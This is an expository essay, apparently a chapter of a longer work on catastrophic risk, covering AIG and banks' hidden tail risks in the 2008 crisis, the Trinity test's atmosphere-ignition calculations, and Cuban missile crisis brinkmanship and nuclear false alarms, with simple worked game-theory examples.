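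This fits the idea of a mimic who collects fees until the fund collapses, except that AIGFP deferred some of its staff's pay. George (2018), in *Ex-CEO for AIG Unit Tells UK Court Politics Not Why Bonuses Were Cut*, reports that AIG later wiped out a $600 million bonus pool and that 23 former executives sued it for about $100 million. An earlier claim quoted by Insurance Journal (2009) put the lost deferred pay at almost $780 million. Whichever figure is right, AIGFP's staff already had a large amount of deferred pay at stake, and they built up the exposure anyway. Foster and Young's result would predict this, but so would the much simpler theory that the staff saw no danger.

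Cassano said in August 2007 that he could not see AIGFP "losing one dollar" on the swaps (quoted by the Lowy Institute). In 2010 he maintained that he had not expected real economic losses (PropertyCasualty360, *AIG's Former Executives Defend Due Diligence on Credit Default Swaps*, 2010). He also said that he had offered to be paid only if the accounting losses reversed, and that AIG's management had refused (Eder and Wutkowski, *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG's Cassano, Goldman's Lewis*, 2010). These statements are self-serving, but prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated Cassano and closed their cases without charging him.

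AIGFP's behavior in 2005 is more informative than Cassano's later statements. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the unit decided that December to stop insuring new subprime CDOs because it thought lending standards had deteriorated. A few deals to which it had already committed closed in early 2006. A trader who cared only about the next bonus would have kept insuring them. But AIGFP made no serious effort to hedge or reduce the swaps it had already sold, even though the managers of some of the insured CDOs were replacing older loans with newer and worse ones.

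There is also evidence that some people at AIG did not want to know about the risks. Joseph St. Denis, an auditor whom AIG had hired to sort out its accounting, said that Cassano had kept him away from the valuation of the swaps because Cassano feared he would "pollute the process". In March 2008 the board agreed to exclude AIGFP's losses from the formula for senior executives' bonuses, and AIG's chief executive received over $5 million.

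The decision-makers at AIGFP would probably have acted differently had they known the correct odds, because they stopped selling the new contracts once they began to worry about them. By the test set out at the start of this account, that makes false belief the better explanation of the original bet. But the way AIG paid the decision-makers gave them little reason to look for evidence that they were wrong.

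### Taking the same risk as everyone else

Like AIG, Citigroup thought the top layers of CDOs were safe. It sold "liquidity puts", promises to buy short-term debt issued by CDOs if nobody else wanted it. On a typical $1 billion deal the bank earned $1–2 million a year and had to hold only $1.6 million in capital, so the annual return on that capital could exceed 60%. In Citigroup's models, the chance of having to pay was remote. In 2007 it had to buy all $25 billion of the debt. According to an internal document found by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the traders who arranged these deals were paid for generating them without regard to later losses.

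According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, regulators had noticed that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but they concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing.

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that investment managers had an incentive to take hidden tail risks, and to take the same ones as everyone else. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that managers were increasingly judged against one another. A manager who avoids a popular risk falls behind every year that it pays off, and his clients leave. If he takes the risk and it goes wrong, his rivals lose money too and he doesn't stand out. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who was in the audience, called the paper's premise largely misguided.

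Rajan suggested that managers should keep part of their pay in the funds they ran until some time after they left. Foster and Young's arithmetic suggests that this would not have stopped a manager determined to fake skill, though it might have given honest managers a reason to ask more questions.

Rajan wrote mainly about managers and their clients. In *Too Many to Fail* (2007), Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer explained why banks might want to fail together. If one bank fails, a healthy competitor can buy it, so the government doesn't need to step in. If many fail at once, there are too few buyers, and the government may find a bailout cheaper than letting them all close.

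Suppose two banks can each lend to property developers or to shipping firms. Each industry has an independent 10% chance of collapsing, and a bank fails if the industry it lends to collapses. A rescue is worth 20 to a bank, but comes only if both banks fail. If only one fails, the survivor can buy it at a bargain price, a gain worth 5. If the banks lend to different industries, each expects 0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 5 = 0.65 from rescues and bargains. If both lend to property, each expects 0.1 × 20 = 2, so they choose the same industry. The average number of failures is the same either way, but the chance that both banks fail rises from 1% to 10%.

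Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole developed a related argument in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). When banks run short of cash, a central bank can help by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for everyone. Cutting rates across the economy to help one bank would do more harm than good, so the central bank does it only when many banks are in trouble. A cautious bank earns lower profits every year and gets little benefit from the rescue. A bank therefore has more reason to take risks when other banks are taking them too.

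In a small example with ten banks, a bank earns 5 if it holds back. If it takes the risk, it has a 90% chance of earning 8 and a 10% chance of losing 50. The government covers 45 of each bank's loss, but only if at least six banks are in trouble.

| One bank's expected profit | Fewer than five others take the risk | Five or more others take the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 5 | 5 |
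| It takes the risk | 2.2 | 6.7 |

As in the stag hunt, there are two equilibria, one cautious and one reckless. Unlike the hunters, who all prefer the cautious one, these banks prefer the reckless one. If all ten take the risk, they gain a total of 17 compared with holding back, while taxpayers lose an expected 45. Talking to each other would not help, because the taxpayers who would object are not part of the discussion.

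At these figures, taking the risk is worthwhile for a bank that thinks a rescue is more than about 62% likely once enough banks are in trouble. It is hard to know whether bankers in 2005 were that confident, and the government did let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt the day before it saved AIG. The argument also assumes that bankers had considered the possibility of a crash.

### Did the bankers know?

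*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price. There was some evidence that these banks did worse, although they should have done better if badly designed pay caused the crisis. Bigger cash bonuses and more stock options did not predict worse results either. The chief executives did not sell their shares in time and lost about $30 million each on average, which is evidence against the idea that they knew what was coming.

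Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann replied in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the money executives had already taken out should also be counted. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both groups had large net gains even after their remaining shares collapsed. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, cleared $246.3 million between 2005 and 2007, according to *Rewarding Failure* (2009), a report by the campaign group Public Citizen.

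That weakens the claim that the executives' losses prove they didn't knowingly gamble, but it doesn't prove that they did. An executive who has already cashed out $200 million and still holds $500 million in shares has plenty of reason to avoid a collapse. His incentive to take risks depends on how much he would have earned by running the bank more cautiously, which nobody can observe. Bebchuk and his colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show that pay caused the executives' decisions.

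Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied beliefs more directly in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by examining the private home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. If the managers knew that house prices were too high, they should have sold their houses, or at least avoided buying more. But they did not time the market better than either of two comparison groups, 400 stock analysts who did not cover housing and 400 lawyers. The managers were more likely to buy a second home or move to a bigger house during the boom, and their home investments did worse.

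I would give this more weight than the evidence about chief executives, but it measures only one belief. A manager can expect house prices to keep rising and still know that his CDO would be worthless if they fell. He may also have come to believe in the boom because his living depended on it. Still, the evidence counts strongly against the claim that most of Wall Street saw the crash coming and sold the risk to fools.

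The official inquiry was also divided over the causes. The majority put AIG at the center of the crisis and blamed excessive borrowing, risky investments and lack of transparency, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported. Peter Wallison, a member of the inquiry, dissented and blamed government housing policy.

Hidden tail risk can cause harm even when nobody knows about it, as Foster and Young's self-deceived manager shows. Collective moral hazard requires bankers to believe a crash is possible, because otherwise they have no reason to plan for a rescue. The banks' lenders may be different, because they could lend at low interest rates without thinking much about mortgages, provided they expected the government to pay.

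### Pay and capital rules since the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risk at financial firms. The regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of the agencies proposed one again in 2024, but there was still no final rule by the end of 2025. The SEC adopted a clawback rule in 2022, which requires listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later has to correct. The rule would not apply to a bonus earned by selling disaster insurance if the company reported the premiums accurately.

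Britain went further after the crisis and made senior bankers wait up to eight years for some of their bonuses. Its regulators abolished the cap on bonuses in 2023 and cut the wait to four years in October 2025. The European Union still limits bonuses to the size of a banker's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agree.

Some of the changes to the swaps market come closer to what Foster and Young recommended. US dealers must now report their swaps to central databases, so regulators can see who has sold what. Many standard swaps go through clearing houses that require collateral from both sides. Large financial firms trading other swaps generally have to post collateral upfront, whereas AIG posted none when it signed its contracts. These rules would make it much harder today to sell $72 billion of protection on the basis of a good reputation.

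Dodd-Frank also stopped the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single failing firm. Emergency lending must now go through programs with broad eligibility, which the Fed's rules define as open to at least five firms. Congress wanted to prevent another AIG loan, but the restriction also means that a bank that fails alone is less likely to get help than one that gets into trouble with many others. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model depends on this difference. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Fed offered loans to banks generally and valued their bonds at face value instead of the lower market price. The banks with the largest unhedged losses had the most to gain from these terms.

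Higher capital requirements address both problems, because they make shareholders bear more of the loss whatever the traders believed. International rules once let banks hold common equity of as little as 2% of their risk-adjusted assets. The Basel III agreement raised this to 7%, including a buffer that banks can use in bad times, and added up to 3.5 percentage points for the largest banks. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 can take a gamble that gains 1 with a probability of 90% and loses 20 with a probability of 10%. The gamble loses 1.1 on average. But if the bank has equity of 2, its shareholders can lose at most 2, so they gain 0.7 on average. With equity of 7, they still gain 0.2 on average. They would turn the gamble down only if equity were above 9.

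US regulators proposed a further increase in capital requirements for large banks in 2023, but they had not adopted it by the end of 2025. In November 2025 they relaxed a separate limit on how much the biggest banks can borrow, which counts all assets equally, however safe the bank says they are.

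## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in an explosion code-named Trinity. The physicists who built it thought that it could not set fire to the air. They were right, unlike AIG's traders, who thought their swaps were safe. But the physicists had to reach their conclusion before anyone had exploded such a bomb, and a mistake could have killed everyone on Earth, including themselves.

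### The question in 1942

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023).

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat from fission to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). He then asked what would stop fusion from also starting in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release a lot of energy, which might heat the surrounding nitrogen until it reacted too.

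In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe then calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he came back.

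### What the physicists calculated

A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied this condition to the air in LA-602, a 1946 report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. The report came a year after Trinity, but Bethe insisted that the answer had been clear before the test.

Manhattan Project physicists compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that the hot air would lose. Most of the loss comes from radiation emitted by hot electrons. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of sustaining the reaction. The air could ignite only at a temperature where the gain exceeded the loss.

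Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, two nuclei react every time they touch, each reaction releases 17.7 million electron volts, and all of that energy stays where the reaction happened. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than the reactions supplied it at every temperature.

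At temperatures approaching 10 million electron volts, or more than 100 billion degrees, the energy losses were only a small multiple of the gains, a margin they called "disquieting". But starting a reaction would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, far bigger than any then under consideration, because it would have to heat a sphere of air tens of meters in radius. In a fireball of that size, radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy, a process called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton.

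Bethe (1946) explained the physics to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He estimated that the air or water around a real bomb reached only about a million degrees, because the heat also had to warm the bomb's casing and machinery. He put the center of an ordinary star at 20 million degrees. Stars contain all the main elements in air and water, so if any of these could burn quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have used it up. Bethe offered this only as supporting evidence, because physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

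LA-602 ends less firmly than Bethe's article. The paper calls it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but it also calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

### Compton's threshold

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage that made the interview famous, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later writers have misreported these odds. Horgan, for example, gives them as one in three million.

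There are good reasons to doubt the story. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster, only a comparison of energy gained and lost. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The three-in-a-million figure may be a real threshold Compton had in mind, or a misunderstanding.

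Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", though he had earlier told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, according to Time, that it "seems extremely unlikely".

If Compton did use the threshold, it was high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A planner who believed that the bomb would prevent an invasion of Japan that would kill hundreds of thousands could accept that risk. But the figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent calculated that a limit consistent with how governments already regulate radiation hazards would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even giving no value to future generations. That is three billion times smaller than three in a million.

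### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's "simply impossible" was a conclusion from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated probability is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

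A safety report can only supply P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is about one in a million, or a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would barely change it. A claim that something is impossible has the same weakness, because it sets only P(X | A) to zero.

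A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss the safety case for an American particle collider, in which physicists used an argument with around 30 steps to bound the risk of one kind of disaster at two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found that the safety case had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The estimated risk was still tiny after correcting for this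 error.

Some risk estimates are so small that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the odds of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, though no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two cancel out. Teller had supplied a plausible mechanism for the atmosphere. (The objection has even less force where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says of AI.)

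A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what number to use for P(X | not A). Even if the physicists' argument was flawed, air might fail to burn for reasons they had overlooked. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.3% to meet Compton's supposed threshold. That seems plausible, but it is a guess.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion greatly reduce the chance that all of them are flawed. In the example above, a second independent argument that was equally reliable would cut the chance that both are flawed to one in a million, and the total risk to about two in a billion. The Los Alamos physicists had arguments based on the energy balance, the size of bomb required, and the evidence from the stars. These were not fully independent, because a small group of colleagues had developed them using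 much of the same nuclear theory.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, weapons scientists at Los Alamos seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. A megaton is the explosive energy of one million tons of TNT.

Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant theory but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, which draws on press reports from 1954, the fallout poisoned several hundred people.

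The error was a factor of between two and four. A similar error in LA-602 could have eliminated the safety margin at the most extreme temperatures it considered, but a real bomb was far too cool to reach those temperatures. Castle Bravo is therefore weak evidence that Trinity was dangerous, but much better evidence that excellent physicists can leave out an important reaction even when they have every reason to be careful.

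### The fear of a German bomb

When Compton and Oppenheimer first discussed the problem, they decided to keep working on the bomb while others checked the physics, because Germany might be building one too. This was reasonable, since only an explosion could ignite the air. Compton reportedly said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. If he meant it, fear of Germany could justify building the bomb quickly but not testing it before the calculations were finished.

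A rival reduces the safety gained by abstaining. Whether a bomb of a given type can ignite the air is a fact of physics, so the danger would be the same whether Germany or America built it. If the probability that it can is p, and Germany has a 60% chance of exploding such a bomb if the Americans hold back, abstaining lowers the chance of catastrophe only from p to 0.6p. If the air does not burn, abstaining may also leave Hitler as the only leader with atomic weapons. There was little reason to expect the Germans to be more careful. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of a runaway reaction, but according to Nautilus, Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted that they could finish it in time to affect the war.

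The German program had lost priority in 1942, as Richard Rhodes writes in his introduction to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. He saw no reason to stay after he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left around the end of that year.

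Almost all of his colleagues stayed. In the example above, the 60% had by then fallen to nearly zero, so going ahead with the test created almost all of whatever danger existed. Preemption explains why the project began in such a hurry, but not why the test went ahead in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Rhodes gives other reasons. The United States was preparing to invade Japan, and President Truman's advisers expected very heavy casualties on both sides. American leaders also hoped to end the war before the Soviet Union joined it and could claim part of Japan. By then, the government had committed more than $2 billion to the project. In a postwar speech excerpted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer said the scientists had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing".

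### Nobody else had a say

Unlike the thrift owners, the physicists still had something to lose. Still, a purely selfish person who dies is no worse off if everybody else dies too. Such a person would treat a three in a million chance of ending the world like a three in a million chance of dying in a road accident, and might accept it for a modest reward. But Oppenheimer's alarm in 1942 suggests that he was thinking about more than his own life.

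On the favorable reading, the scientists were careful. They identified a terrible possibility, checked it using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and went ahead once they had ruled it out. Their behavior at the test fits this reading. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, and Bethe told Horgan that his only worry was that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped design the part that started the reaction. Knowing the true odds would not have changed their decision, so this was not a case of false belief.

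On a critical reading, a few dozen people gambled with everyone's lives without asking them. The physicists who judged the danger were also building the bomb, and secrecy prevented almost anyone else from checking their work. LA-602 stayed classified until 1973. The physicists had good grounds for their confidence, but the people at risk had no way to know that. Kent argues that society should agree on an acceptable limit on risk well before a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. A public debate was impossible in wartime, but the project could have asked a few trusted outside physicists to look for mistakes.

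The complaint about consent is strongest for a much more ordinary danger, radioactive fallout. Trinity spread it across eastern New Mexico, where about 65,000 people lived in the counties most at risk. The scientists and soldiers who ran the test knew little about how fallout would affect local residents and paid little attention to the question. Studies decades later found that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

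## The Cuban missile crisis and nuclear forces on alert

The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb wanted to rule out the danger of igniting the atmosphere before they went ahead. Governments with nuclear weapons later found that they could use danger to their advantage. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy took steps he knew might lead to nuclear war in order to get the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba. Long-range missiles created a different problem, because each side now had a reason to fire early if it thought the other was about to.

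### The threat that leaves something to chance

By 1962, an American president who attacked the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons had to expect nuclear retaliation. This made it hard to credibly threaten war over anything less than national survival. If giving way means a loss of 1 and nuclear war means a loss of 99, a rational leader won't start the war to avoid giving way, and the opponent knows this.

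The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a war can still take a step that might start one. In the example, a 1% chance of war is about as bad as giving way, so a leader might well accept a risk of that size. Schelling (1980) called this tactic "the threat that leaves something to chance" and gave it a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

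He later compared the idea to a quarrel between two mountaineers roped together beside a crevasse, an image retold in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe it. But if he edges toward the drop, where the ground is slippery, they might both fall, and the other may give in before that happens.

Brinkmanship works in a nuclear crisis only if war could start without the leader choosing it, for example through a nervous officer or a skirmish that gets out of hand. A leader with perfect control of his forces could only threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, and nobody would believe that threat.

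### How much risk a state will run

The political scientist Robert Powell built a formal bargaining model of this kind of crisis in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, in which either side can destroy the other even after being attacked. One of the paper's central ideas is critical risk, the highest risk of war that a state will accept before it gives way.

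Suppose that a state gets w if its opponent yields, s if it yields itself, and −d if there is a war. If it stands firm, war breaks out with probability r, and otherwise the opponent yields. Standing firm is better than yielding when

(1 − r)w − rd > s

which rearranges to

r < (w − s)/(w + d)

If winning is worth 1, yielding −1 and war −99, the highest probability of war the state will accept rather than yield is 2/100, or 2%. If war is about ten times worse, at −999, the limit falls to 0.2%. Unlike the insolvent thrift owners, the state expects to suffer the damage itself, so it accepts a lower probability of catastrophe when the catastrophe would be larger. But the expected loss from war at the limit is about 2 in both cases.

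A state can also win by tolerating more risk than its opponent. If yielding would mean a loss of 3 for the other state instead of 1, that state will accept a risk of up to 4%. At a risk of 3%, only the first state yields. Each government therefore has a motive to appear to care enormously about the outcome, whether or not it does.

If each side knew how much risk the other would accept, the side willing to accept less would yield immediately and nobody would run any risk. The danger arises because each side has to guess the other's limit. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) showed that when neither side knows how determined the other is, the more determined one may still lose. In some cases, greater resolve makes a state less likely to prevail.

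This gets worse the longer a crisis lasts. The hazard rate is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 1% per day, and a state that will accept at most a 2% risk expects its opponent to yield tomorrow, so it waits. If the opponent doesn't yield, the same reasoning applies the next day, because the state considers only the risk still ahead. Over 13 days, the total risk comes to 12%, six times what the state would have accepted at the start.

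In this example, the two states together have nothing to gain, because one gets 1 and the other gets −1 whichever yields. Each would lose 99 in a war, which would also harm many countries outside the dispute. A planner who counted everyone's interests would accept no risk of war to settle who yields. Kennedy would have disputed these payoffs, since he thought that yielding to an aggressor invited a worse crisis later. That is a reason to accept some risk, but each government decides for itself whether it applies.

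### October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade the island, but on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

The blockade forced Khrushchev to choose between turning his ships around and risking a fight at sea that both leaders might be unable to stop, though it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

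An invasion would have been more likely to remove the missiles, but also more likely to start a nuclear war. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added this trade-off to his earlier work, which had almost entirely ignored military strength. In the newer model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more determined.

The leaders controlled little of the danger. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without asking Moscow for permission. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favored bombing an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but he held back. Around the same time, another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.

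Meanwhile, the US Navy was hunting Soviet submarines near the blockade line. It dropped small practice depth charges to make them surface, not knowing that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the main evidence about one of them, B-59. Its batteries were exhausted, so it surfaced on the night of 27 October among American destroyers, while low-flying American aircraft fired their guns nearby.

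Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said in 2012 that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had started. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, noticed that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

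Ketov wasn't aboard B-59, and the accounts disagree. Vadim Orlov, who headed B-59's radio intercept unit, said the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky spoke of sinking the Americans, then calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and a political officer before surfacing. In his only known public talk about the incident, Arkhipov mentioned neither the order nor his own part in stopping it, though he did say that a captain in that position might have dived and used his weapons. It is reasonable to conclude that B-59 came dangerously close to firing, but the witnesses' accounts don't establish the popular story that one man saved the world.

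According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invading army.

Brinkmanship explains the blockade but not these dangers, because a risk puts pressure on an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. Washington did not know about the torpedoes, so they made war more likely without giving Khrushchev any bargaining power. Suppose Kennedy would accept at most a 2% risk of war and thought the blockade carried a 1.5% risk. If hidden dangers added another percentage point, his false belief about the risk led him to exceed his own limit. Knowing about the warheads would probably have strengthened his case against an invasion.

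Kennedy's own estimate was much higher. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, he later said that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to be between one in three and even. These odds are hard to reconcile with the formula. With winning worth 1 and yielding −1, a state would accept a one in three chance of war only if war were no more than five times as bad as winning is good. Alternatively, if war is worth −99, Kennedy must have thought yielding was about a third as bad as a nuclear war. Perhaps he did not mean a full nuclear war, or the odds he gave later were not the odds he had acted on. Game theorists rarely put numbers on the risk in 1962, as Dixit and colleagues complain in another version of their paper, *The Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic chicken game*.

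On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. The deal helped by making it less painful to yield. If a deal raises the value of yielding from −1 to 0, the limit in the formula falls from 2% to 1%, and the side offered it will give way sooner. The arrangement over Turkey stayed secret for years, which made the crisis look more like a pure contest of nerve than it had been.

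### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments can also end up at war when neither is trying to win anything. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side feared that the other might attack out of fear.

Suppose that a country loses 100 in a nuclear war if it waits and is hit first, but 90 if it fires first and destroys some of its enemy's missiles. It loses nothing if there is peace. If its government thinks that an attack is coming with probability q, the expected loss is 100q from waiting and 90 from firing, so it fires only if q is above 90%. If the enemy's missiles and command posts are easy to destroy, firing first might reduce the loss to 40, and the government would then fire if q is above 40%.

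Now suppose that this more vulnerable government sees a 25% chance that its rival wants a war, which is not enough on its own to make it fire. It also sees a 20% chance that the rival is peaceful but wrongly expects an attack and is about to preempt it. The combined 45% chance is enough to make it fire. The rival may be thinking the same way. This is a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer peace but neither can rely on the other to wait.

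One solution is to put missiles on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find. A country that can retaliate after any attack has less reason to launch quickly, and its enemy gains less by striking first. For missiles in fixed silos, the usual solution has been launch on warning, firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The enemy then gains little by attacking the silos because they will be empty. But under this policy, a faulty sensor could lead a country to start a nuclear war.

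Launch on warning also leaves very little time to decide. By the early 1970s, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles launched from the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An older radar network gave only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles launched from submarines off the coast. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching under attack, because a president no longer had to wait for proof that an attack had taken place.

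In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried another solution, a system called Perimeter that could transmit launch orders if nuclear bombs had gone off and contact with the leadership had been lost. Only a few people in a bunker would still be involved. A leader who trusts such a system has less need to launch on warning, since retaliation will follow even if he is dead. But Blair was uneasy about how much of the process it automated.

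### The false alarms

Missile warning systems have given false alarms since their early years. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which triggered a report of a missile attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet attack. A later collection from the National Security Archive puts the number of incoming missiles displayed at 1,400. Software for simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the pattern on the screens matched an all-out attack, so operators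 couldn't dismiss it as an obvious glitch.

Three more false alarms followed in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. In the June alarms, a NORAD computer that should have reported "000" missile launches replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be coming. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that engineers could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

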